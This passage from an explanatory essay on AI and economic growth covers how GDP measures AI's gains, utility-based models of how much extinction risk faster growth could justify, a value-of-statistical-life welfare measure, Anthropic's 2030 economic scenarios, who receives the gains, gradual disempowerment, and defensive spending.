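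Horii's theory strengthens this objection because it calculates growth the way official statisticians do. In the model, the GDP line eventually returns to its earlier slope after a permanent increase in invention. A smooth line is therefore only weak evidence that technology advances at a steady pace, though it is no evidence that a jump is coming.

GDP growth partly reflects how widely progress has spread. Wentworth suggests that US growth was faster when many industries were improving at once, and slower over the past two decades because progress was mostly in information technology. Builders, for example, still make most new houses much as they did in the late 20th century. If AI transformed only software and research, GDP growth might hardly change, whereas similar progress in housing, health care and transport would show up much more clearly in GDP growth.

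If GDP growth stays near 2% as AI improves, data on individual products could help explain why. Output of legal advice, software and entertainment might be growing very fast while their shares of spending fall. In that case, the slow growth would reflect a shift in spending, and AI might be helping people far more than GDP suggests. But if output of most products is growing by only about 2%, the simpler explanation is that AI has not yet changed much of the economy.

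## How much better off would very fast growth make people?

If GDP grew by 15% or 30% a year, people would consume far more, but their lives would not improve in proportion, because an extra dollar helps a rich person less than a poor one. The benefit of fast growth therefore depends on how rich people are to begin with and how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer.

### How extra consumption loses its value

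Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and they usually model it with one formula:

u(c) = U + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here c is a person's consumption, U is a constant, and γ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as the person consumes more. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three-quarters if γ is 2.

If γ is 1, economists replace the formula with its logarithmic version, u = U + ln c. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same 0.69 units of utility, whether from $1,000 a year to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million, and utility can rise without limit. If γ is 2, the formula becomes u = U − 1/c, and utility stays below U however much a person consumes. Someone who starts at c = 1 can gain at most 1 unit. Doubling their consumption gives them half of that gain, and a tenfold rise gives them 90%.

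| Growth per year | Consumption after 15 years | Gain if γ = 1 | Gain if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 15% | 8.1 times | 2.10 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 51 times | 3.94 | 0.98 |

With logarithmic utility, 30% growth brings nearly twice the gain of 15% growth, but if utility has a ceiling, it brings only about a tenth more, because 15% growth already achieves most of the possible gain from extra consumption.

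A ceiling on utility also makes growth far more valuable in poor countries. Suppose someone consumes a twentieth as much as the person in the table. If γ is 2, doubling the poorer person's consumption raises their utility by 10, while unlimited consumption would raise the richer person's by only 1. With logarithmic utility, doubling consumption raises both people's utility by the same amount.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values of γ from 0.7 to 2. They say this range comfortably covers the reasonable estimates, and they prefer values above 1. Researchers estimate γ from how people save and take financial risks. None of them have observed people whose consumption rose fiftyfold, so any value of γ is a guess for increases that large.

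### How much risk would faster growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) used this formula to ask how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, society chooses how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

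Comparing growth with lives requires a value for a year of life. A typical estimate values the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, which is roughly six times average consumption. With a 1% risk of death, running the AI for one more year therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. It also raises consumption by 10%, so the risk is worth taking at first. But as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra consumption. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

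How soon the value of a year of life reaches 10 depends on γ. If γ is 1, the value is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. If γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only about 1.57.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
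| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, running it would cost 12% of a year's consumption from the start, and the average American should refuse to run it at any of these values of γ. Someone with half the average consumption should still accept if γ is 2, because a year of life is then worth only 2.5 times what they consume in a year. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so the results show how much γ matters but not what the right decision is.

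With γ at 2 and U at 7, the value that fits American data, the formula also puts utility at zero when consumption is a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people consume less than that, and the formula implausibly implies that they would be better off dead. It therefore probably exaggerates how much growth helps the very poor.

### Longer lives can matter more than unlimited wealth

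A second version of the model compares never using AI with using it permanently after a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which the gamble is still worth taking.

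| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption hardly changes the acceptable risk, because people would get close to the ceiling anyway. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk about sixfold.

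Most of the increase comes from longer lives. The model discounts future utility by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for the chance of dying, so a steady stream of utility is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of it. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing all 67 leaves an expected 50, the same as before, so people could accept that much risk even if AI added nothing to consumption. There is no ceiling on the utility from longer life, because another year is worth as much as the one before it, apart from the discounting.

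Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces the death rate. In the case with infinite consumption and γ at 2, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't change the death rate, because more of what people value is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives of all future generations now count almost fully.

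### What these answers depend on

The simplest version assumes that consumption never grows again once society switches the AI off. Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, allowed for growth of 2% a year without AI. In one case this cut the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, but in most other cases it made little difference.

Besides accepting or refusing the gamble, society can pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated what that would be worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, but with a middling guess, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. Most of the other assumptions Jones tried gave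 at least 1%, even with no value placed on future generations.

Waiting is another option, but it would also delay growth. Houlden considered a six-month pause that would reduce a 1% yearly risk by a tenth or a twentieth, when AI would otherwise bring 30% growth. The pause raised welfare only if extra consumption kept much of its value as people got richer, and then only if people discounted the future little or the pause cut the risk by a tenth.

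A more serious objection is that the model treats human extinction as only a large number of individual deaths. A 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of people. If γ is 2, the model therefore implies that it would be worth killing 29% of the world's population to give the survivors 10% growth and half the death rate, which few people would accept. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two kinds of risk differently and that this could lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the difference has an evolutionary basis, because a family or a species can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from extinction.

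People who care only about those already alive can reach the opposite conclusion. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without better medicine. On this view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The argument leaves out people who would never be born if humanity died out, and Bostrom says a complete answer would have to consider other important factors.

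Growiec and Prettner get much lower figures than Jones from nearly the same formula. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, they find an acceptable risk of 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if γ is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

Most of the gap arises because they assume that life has no value at subsistence, so they set utility to zero there. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At that level, utility is already close to its maximum, so growth can add hardly anything. If people consumed 47 times the subsistence level, which is much more realistic, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 would be just over 1%, which is still small but about a thousand times the published figure.

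Growiec and Prettner also doubt that the public's attitude to risk will decide the matter. A few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make the choice for everyone, and they may be unusually willing to take risks or feel that competition forces them to.

### New products can raise the ceiling

All these calculations assume that the ceiling on utility is fixed. Trammell questions this in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* by imagining a society whose only product is horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less utility than the last, and would conclude that utility has a ceiling. They would be right as long as horses were the only product, but new products can raise the ceiling. A middle-class person today, with medicine, heating and telephones, is probably better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else.

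Nathan Rothschild was the richest person in the world in the 1830s. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes Trammell and Jones' observation that he died in 1836, aged 58, of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. More money would not have helped him, because antibiotics did not yet exist.

Trammell and Jones use this idea in the earlier example of food and string quartets, in which the arrival of quartets lowers GDP growth from 5% towards 1%. They assume that each product can add only a limited amount to a person's utility.

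If nobody had invented quartets, GDP would have kept growing by 5% a year without limit, but utility would have stalled just below the most that food can provide. With quartets, utility can approach the sum of the limits for food and quartets, so the slower-growing future is better, as in Trammell's earlier example with two goods. Trammell and Jones add that calling GDP a measure of production instead of welfare doesn't solve the problem, since a world that produces vastly more of something people hardly want is no better.

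A higher ceiling would also increase the risk that AI's benefits could justify. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and no change in the death rate, the acceptable chance of extinction was 7%. If products that only AI could invent raised the ceiling by a tenth, it would be about 16%. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on what AI invents than on whether consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite.

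### Measuring welfare by what people pay for safety

How far the ceiling has risen is hard to measure, because people's spending doesn't show it directly. Adding health and leisure to real consumption, as Jones and Klenow did, doesn't solve this, because the consumption figure has the same flaw. Trammell and Jones propose starting instead from how much people have to lose by dying.

They use the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay to lower their risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year. Together, 10,000 workers receive $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. It is related to utility as follows:

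value of a statistical life = remaining lifetime utility ÷ utility of an extra dollar

People may pay more for safety because their lives have become better, or because they have become richer and miss the money less. To tell these reasons apart, economists need to know how quickly the utility of an extra dollar falls over time.

They can infer this from interest rates. Suppose savings earn 5% a year, and people value utility next year 1% less than utility today, a preference known as the rate of time preference. If a dollar were going to be just as useful to them next year, they would save more to collect the interest. They stop saving more only when they expect an extra dollar to lose about 4% of its usefulness by next year. The utility of an extra dollar therefore grows at the rate of time preference minus the interest rate, which in this case is −4%. Combining this with the previous equation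 gives:

growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

The method needs no list of products and no price index. Inflation raises both the value of a statistical life and the interest rate, so it cancels out. The method should also capture anything else that makes life more worth living, including clean air and political freedom, because these give people more to lose by dying.

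### Has American life become five times better?

In the United States, the value of a statistical life grew by about 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024 in current dollars, and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. With a 1% rate of time preference, lifetime utility grew by 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year, so it was about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. Estimating the value of a statistical life by assuming that it rises in line with income gives a fivefold rise in lifetime utility instead.

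The published abstract of Trammell and Jones gives a more than fivefold rise in utility, while the usual method of putting consumption into a fixed utility formula gives about a doubling. One explanation for the gap is that new and better products raised the ceiling on utility. Longer lives explain only a little of it. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* puts the remaining life expectancy of a 25-year-old American man at 42.5 years in 1940 and 47.4 in 1980.

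But the estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. One percentage point more, compounded over 84 years, cuts the result by more than half.

| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 compared with 1940 |
|---|---|
| Treasury bills | 11.9 times |
| Treasury bills + 1 point (main estimate) | 5.1 times |
| Treasury bills + 2 points | 2.2 times |
| Treasury bills + 3 points | About the same |
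| Treasury bills + 4 points | 0.4 times |

Investors accept a low return on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, because they are safe and easy to sell. The rate that guides most people's saving is therefore probably higher. Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to account for this, but nobody knows the right amount. Adding four points instead lowers lifetime utility by more than half.

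A fall that large is hard to believe, because it would mean that Americans in 1940, before doctors could prescribe penicillin, had more than twice as much to lose by dying as Americans do now. That is a good reason to doubt the four points. But someone who rejects an interest rate because of the answer it gives is relying on a prior belief about how much life has improved, which the method was supposed to test.

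The pattern over time also suggests large errors. In a draft from March 2026, lifetime utility grew by 10.1% a year in the 1940s, enough to almost triple it, but by only 1.1% a year in the 1950s. Since 1980 it has fallen by 0.5% a year, or about a fifth in total, despite the internet and much better treatment for heart disease. The fall may come from joining two kinds of data, because the figures up to 1980 are for men aged 18 to 30, while the latest one is a government value for all Americans. Trammell warned in the earlier post that we might learn little from such a comparison.

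Even if the data were perfect, a rise in what people pay for safety might not mean that their lives had improved. They might pay more because fewer of them believe in heaven, because they feel more strongly that others depend on them, or because workers have become more aware of dangers they used to underestimate. Trammell regards the result as slight evidence for each of these explanations and for a real improvement in people's lives.

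Evidence that doesn't depend on interest rates also suggests that the usual figures miss a lot. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports that two MIT researchers used AI to track how products improved across nearly a century of Sears catalogues. They concluded that Americans' consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold based on existing price indexes. That supports the claim that better products matter, though it can't confirm a fivefold rise in welfare.

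### Which gains from AI would matter most?

Suppose AI only made existing products cheaper, and consumption in a rich country grew by 30% a year. If γ is 2, people would have 90% of all the benefit they could ever get from higher consumption after about nine years. Decades of further growth could add at most the remaining 10%. After the first nine years, their lives could improve much further only if AI gave them something new or helped them live longer.

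Health may be the clearest case in which GDP growth is a poor measure of how much people benefit. Murphy and Topel, in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimated that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to current and future Americans. If the cure were cheap, hardly any of that value would appear in GDP.

Faster, Please! quotes Trammell and Jones as suggesting that AI benefits that GDP misses may show up as a rise in the value of a statistical life. But over a few years, errors in estimating that value would probably hide any improvement that wasn't enormous. Many of the estimates also come from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If robots took over those jobs, economists would need another way to estimate what people will pay to stay alive.

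## Who would receive the gains?

GDP growth measures how fast a country's total income rises, but not who gets the increase. Suppose one person in a ten-person economy earns $90 and the other nine earn $10 each. If the richest person's income rises by 20%, to $108, and the other nine gain nothing, GDP still grows by 10%, from $180 to $198.

### Counting people instead of dollars

GDP growth is an average of everyone's income growth, weighted by each person's share of total income. In the example, the richest person's 20% growth has a weight of one half. With equal weights, growth would be (1/10 × 20%) + (9/10 × 0%), or 2%. The economists Aitken and Weale, who have estimated such figures for Britain, call the equally weighted average "democratic" and the usual one "plutocratic".

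Equal weights also suit logarithmic utility, under which a 1% rise in income adds the same amount to anyone's utility. If the value of extra income falls faster than that as people get richer, equal weights still undercount gains to the poor.

A simple average of percentage changes in income can mislead, though. If a lawyer's income falls from $100,000 to $50,000 while an electrician's rises from $50,000 to $100,000, the average of −50% and +100% is +25%, but the two have only swapped incomes. *A Democratic Measure of Household Income Growth* (2018) avoids this problem by using the geometric mean of incomes, which stays the same after a swap.

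That study found that British household income grew 0.20% a year between 2005/6 and 2015/16 when every household counted equally, compared with 0.52% on the usual measure. But when Aitken and Weale covered all national income from 2006 to 2017, growth was 0.1 percentage points a year faster with equal weighting than on the usual measure. Their later estimate includes companies' undistributed profits and public services, most of which they assume households receive equally. The comparison can therefore depend on what counts as income.

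In *Measuring growth democratically*, published in The Financial Express, Kemal Derviş, a former economy minister of Turkey, calls the usual weights "one dollar, one vote". He thinks they suit judgments about the size of a market or a country's economic power, and objects only to using them to measure progress.

### National accounts by income group

Measuring person-weighted growth requires data on how income is distributed. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2018), in *Distributional National Accounts*, combined tax records, surveys and national accounts to divide all US national income since 1913 among income groups. Blanchet, Saez and Zucman (2023) developed a faster version that gives each group's growth as soon as quarterly GDP figures appear. France's statistics office planned to publish an experimental equally weighted growth figure in 2025, according to *Developing democratic measures of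 income growth* (2025) from ESCoE, a British research centre for economic statistics.

Official US figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Distribution of U.S. Personal Income* (2026) show that average real income grew by about 1.7% a year between 2000 and 2024. Growth was about 2.0% in the bottom few tenths of households and 1.4% in the upper tenths, except the top tenth, where it was slightly above average. Much of the gain at the bottom came from strong wage growth and government payments around the pandemic. Equitable Growth, a think tank that campaigns for such statistics, stresses in *U.S. income data for 2024* that the top tenth's share of income matched its highest level since 2000. The shares of the bottom and the top tenth could both rise because the share going to households between the middle and the top tenth fell.

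The AI boom had not yet produced a visible gap in these figures in 2025. Early estimates in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Distribution of Personal Income* put income growth, before adjusting for inflation, between 4.1% for the poorest fifth of households and 5.8% for the next fifth. Weighting the fifths by income gives growth of 4.9%, and weighting them equally gives 5.0%.

But personal income excludes capital gains, so these figures would leave out most of what people made from rising AI share prices. In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Khanna (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence similarly thinks AI's effects may barely appear in statistics but could widen wealth inequality.

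Estimates of each income group's share are also less certain than estimates of GDP. *The Rise of Income and Wealth Inequality in America* (Saez and Zucman, 2020) found that the top 1%'s share of income before tax rose from 10% in 1978 to about 19% in 2018. Gerald Auten and David Splinter found a much smaller rise, largely because they made different assumptions about income missing from tax returns.

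### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Past data can't show how the gains from much more powerful AI would be divided, so economists use models. In the scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues treat the US economy as a large collection of tasks, each done by a person or by capital. AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. The gain in total factor productivity is roughly:

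labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those done with AI × saving per task

In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%. Acemoglu multiplies similar quantities but uses much smaller values. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also add capital to do the automated work.

When AI takes over a task, the owner of the machine receives the whole wage for that task, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. Displaced workers need time to find other jobs, since a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Demand also grows for work that AI can't do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of construction, where faster designs and permits could lead to more projects and higher pay for builders.

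The table shows each scenario's assumptions and the model's predictions for the start of 2030. Changes in GDP, wages and income are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
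| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total income of workers | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income of capital owners | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by a third, but the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

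The effects would also differ among workers. About 47% of the labour force would still have cognitive jobs but earn less than they would without AI, and another 8% would be unemployed because of AI. Judged by wages alone, more than half of workers would therefore be worse off in an economy growing by 15% a year. Many of them own shares or have pensions that would rise in value, but the model doesn't include how ownership is distributed. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also expected rapid AI progress to concentrate wealth further.

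Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, and the typical answers implied GDP 8.6% higher by 2030, close to the middle scenario. The starting labour share of 60% is a conventional value, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports 53% for the second quarter of 2026, a record low, so the predicted fall in the share is more informative than its level.

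Automated research adds little, even in the extreme scenario. In the model, research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a GDP that is a third larger pays for about a third more research. This raises the yearly growth of useful ideas from 1.67% to 2.02%, but by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The model doesn't include new ideas improving AI itself, so any such feedback has to be built into the savings per task that the scenarios assume.

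### What if capital is scarce?

How much workers gain depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add data centres and other capital. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, which leaves less of the productivity gain for wages. For their main results, Korinek and colleagues assume that the amount of capital rises by 3% for every 1% rise in what owners can charge. They also reran the extreme scenario with values other than 3%.

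| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (main results) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

With the lowest value, GDP is still a fifth higher than it would have been without AI, but the average wage is 9% lower. Korinek and colleagues prefer 3% because investors around the world can finance computing capacity and companies can build it in a year or two. They acknowledge that saving at historical rates would imply a lower figure, so a prolonged shortage of chips or electricity would make their wage forecasts too optimistic.

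The model also assumes that wages adjust gradually, but cognitive workers would lose a great deal whether wages adjusted quickly or slowly. If cognitive wages could fall at once, they would end up 42% lower, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly adjusted, they would be 2.8% higher, but unemployment among these workers would reach 24%.

### What the scenarios leave out

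The model assumes that someone buys everything the economy can produce. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that people who lose their jobs normally spend less, which can put other people out of work. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce this effect. Capital owners might spend enough to make up for this loss, but if they saved most of their extra income, both GDP and employment could fall short of the forecast.

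The scenarios also omit household production, which probably makes them look worse for workers than they should. People benefit when AI helps them do their taxes, learn a language or look after a sick relative, even if their wages have fallen, but GDP includes little of this benefit.

The model also leaves out recessions, catastrophic risks and rapid progress in robotics. Robotics matters most for the wage results, because the 34% rise in wages for other work depends on AI being unable to do that work. The model also assumes that displaced workers who find a job in another field immediately earn the full wage there, but in practice people who change occupation often take a large pay cut. Some economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and others thought it underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

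### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Economists' standard reply to the worry that growth leaves some people worse off is that, if total output rises, the winners could in principle fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this as a test of whether an economic change is an improvement.

In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times as much as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would raise those workers' income to what it would have been without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off.

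Other plausible cases leave much less to share. If AI spreads as in the middle scenario but mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks for them and is limited by scarce capital, GDP rises by 7.2% while workers' total income falls. Compensating cognitive workers would then take 84% of the gain in GDP. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces can shift a lot of income away from them while adding little to the total.

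The Kaldor–Hicks test also doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. Amartya Sen objected that if the winners do compensate them, everyone is better off and the test is unnecessary, and if they don't, the losers have no reason to accept it. Kaldor thought that whether to pay compensation was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

History gives little reason to assume that governments would pay. Korinek and colleagues note that transfers on this scale in response to a new technology would be unprecedented, and that American regions hurt by competition from Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

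Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more hopeful. According to Nolan, Clark thinks fast growth would raise enough tax revenue to help displaced workers in ways that are "unimaginable today". But this revenue depends on taxing capital, since total wages hardly rise in the extreme scenario. Countries whose workers lose jobs to foreign AI companies might be unable to tax the winners at all.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) considers sharing the gains a bigger challenge than stimulating growth. It proposes giving every American an investment account, partly funded with shares in AI companies, so that people would receive some of the income from capital without needing a new transfer each year. It concedes that these accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, and recommends extending unemployment insurance for them. It notes that only 52% of the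 world's population has any form of social protection, which would leave many governments with no system for paying compensation.

Another option is to influence the technology itself, for example by encouraging AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. An open letter in July 2026 asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI. The letter's nearly 2,000 signatories included Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). This range of support shows widespread concern, but the letter was too short to settle who should pay whom.

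### Growth that benefits nobody

In the scenarios so far, at least the owners of capital benefit. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a more extreme possibility, a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them. In this scenario, digital minds compete for work and replace parts of themselves with more efficient software. If consciousness, play and affection don't make them more productive, competition might gradually eliminate all three.

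GDP could keep growing in such a society, as it does in the Y = BK economy when owners reinvest everything and nobody consumes. The society also resembles the island of data centres that Korinek and McKelvey imagined for their AI GDP, if the island stopped exporting to people.

The common reply that production needs customers is true only of an economy whose owners invest in order to consume later. AI-run companies could keep buying chips, energy and factories from each other if they aimed to expand, and GDP would include this production even if no person ever consumed the output.

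A better reply is that advanced AI might be conscious, in which case the society would have inhabitants whose welfare would matter even though they weren't human. Bostrom allowed that the most productive systems might resemble human minds, but saw no reason to be confident of it. Even if the systems were conscious, GDP wouldn't measure whether their lives were good.

People could also prevent this outcome by limiting what AI systems may own or how they may compete. Bostrom's case is therefore best read as an extreme example of what growth figures can miss, not as a forecast. How likely the outcome is depends partly on whether people would still have enough influence to set such limits.

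### Could people lose influence while the economy grows?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose this influence without any AI seizing power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives people bargaining power and helps keep institutions responsive to what people want.

If AI could do the same work more cheaply, companies and governments that kept relying on people would fall behind those that didn't. As people's share of income fell, companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that lived off taxes on AI would have less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt. These changes could reinforce each other, because rich companies could lobby for favourable laws while AI-written media shaped what voters thought. GDP might grow quickly throughout, so the usual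 sign of economic trouble, weak or falling GDP, would be missing.

This argument weakens the case for relying on later compensation, because workers would be asking for a share of the gains when employers and governments needed them least.

Even if the labour share fell to zero, shareholders would still receive companies' profits and could vote to replace managers who ignored them. But this protects only people who own enough to live on, and ownership is very unequal. This protection also depends on courts and governments continuing to enforce property rights against whoever controls the most capable AI.

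Another objection is that AI systems that reliably did what people wanted would warn them about the danger and help them respond. On this view, Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires either AI with harmful aims or a breakdown of law and democracy, which are separate problems. But each company's AI could reliably help that company compete and still leave people as a whole with less influence. To prevent that, competitors would have to agree to act together, which good advice from AI might make easier but couldn't guarantee.

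People who don't work can also keep political power. Retired Americans, for example, receive large public benefits, partly because they vote. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because most retirees earned their benefits by working and their government still depends on workers.

Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. Equatorial Guinea, whose rulers kept most of the oil wealth, fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Norway saved much of its oil revenue in a public fund and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, which suggests that arrangements for sharing AI's gains are more likely to last if countries establish them while governments still need their workers.

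That need remains through 2030 in all of Anthropic's scenarios. Even in the extreme one, workers receive 45% of all income, and pay for jobs outside cognitive work rises by a third because employers need more people to do them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument becomes much stronger if robots can do those jobs too.

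## What losses does GDP ignore or count as gains?

Even if everyone received an equal share of the growth from AI, GDP could overstate how much better off they were. GDP counts spending at market prices, so money people spend to protect themselves from a new danger or to keep up with a rival counts the same as money they spend on something they enjoy. It also leaves out losses that nobody pays for, such as dirtier air.

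### Protection against new dangers

Suppose criminals use AI to imitate people's voices and trick their relatives into sending money, so ten million households each pay $100 a year for a service that screens their calls. Household consumption now includes $1 billion a year of call screening, but the households are at best as safe as they were before the scams. If they eat out less to pay for the service, GDP stays the same, but they get $1 billion less in restaurant meals. If they save less instead, GDP may rise, although nobody is better off.

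Economists call this defensive spending, and its effect on GDP depends on who does it. If a bank pays a security company to block AI-aided attacks, the payment is an intermediate input and GDP doesn't change. If the bank raises its fees to cover the cost, nominal GDP rises, but statisticians should treat the higher fees as inflation. The country still loses something, because the security engineers could have been making something people wanted for its own sake.

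It would be hard to subtract defensive spending from GDP, because heating also protects people from the cold and food protects them from hunger. A narrower correction would subtract only the extra spending that a new danger causes, but statisticians would then have to estimate how much people would have spent on security if criminals didn't have AI.

### Contests in which both sides buy AI

*AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, a commentary in Gulf Times, argues that a large and probably growing share of economic activity is competition for advantage. A law firm can use a language model to check every possible precedent before a trial, but if the opposing firm does the same, neither gains a lasting advantage. Similarly, sales stay roughly the same if all competing marketing departments use AI to make more persuasive advertisements. The commentary concludes that such spending benefits neither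 consumers nor GDP.

That is right about GDP when businesses buy the AI as an intermediate input. Other spending on contests does count, as the table shows.

| Buyer | Example | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Company, for immediate use | Rival advertisers pay for AI-written campaigns | None |
| Company, for use over several years | A bank buys security software outright | Rises, as investment |
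| Household | Both sides in a divorce pay for more AI-aided legal work | Rises, as consumption |
| Government | Rival states buy AI for cyberwarfare | Rises, as government spending |

As with call screening, total GDP rises only if the buyers don't cut other spending by the same amount.

Most of these contests have some value. Better legal research may help judges reach the right decision, and well-targeted advertisements may help people find products they are glad to have. Still, contests are one reason AI could become much better at professional work without making customers much better off. According to the commentary, employment and pay in commercial law have kept growing, although experts have predicted for at least two decades that automation would reach the profession.

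### Products that people wish did not exist

A product can also sell well and leave its users worse off. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the Acemoglu paper with the low productivity forecast, estimates how much this could matter. The estimate uses figures from a 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with American college students.

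| | TikTok | Instagram | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment a user would need to give up the platform for a month | $59 | $47 | $53 |
| What a user would pay for everyone in their network to be off it for a month | $28 | $10 | $19 |

The two rows differ because one covers a student quitting TikTok alone and the other covers everyone quitting at once. A student who quits alone misses what their friends are talking about. If everyone quit together, nobody would miss anything, and many students would prefer that. Other people's use of these apps also makes people without accounts worse off. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they would pay $67 for others to deactivate TikTok and $39 for others to deactivate Instagram.

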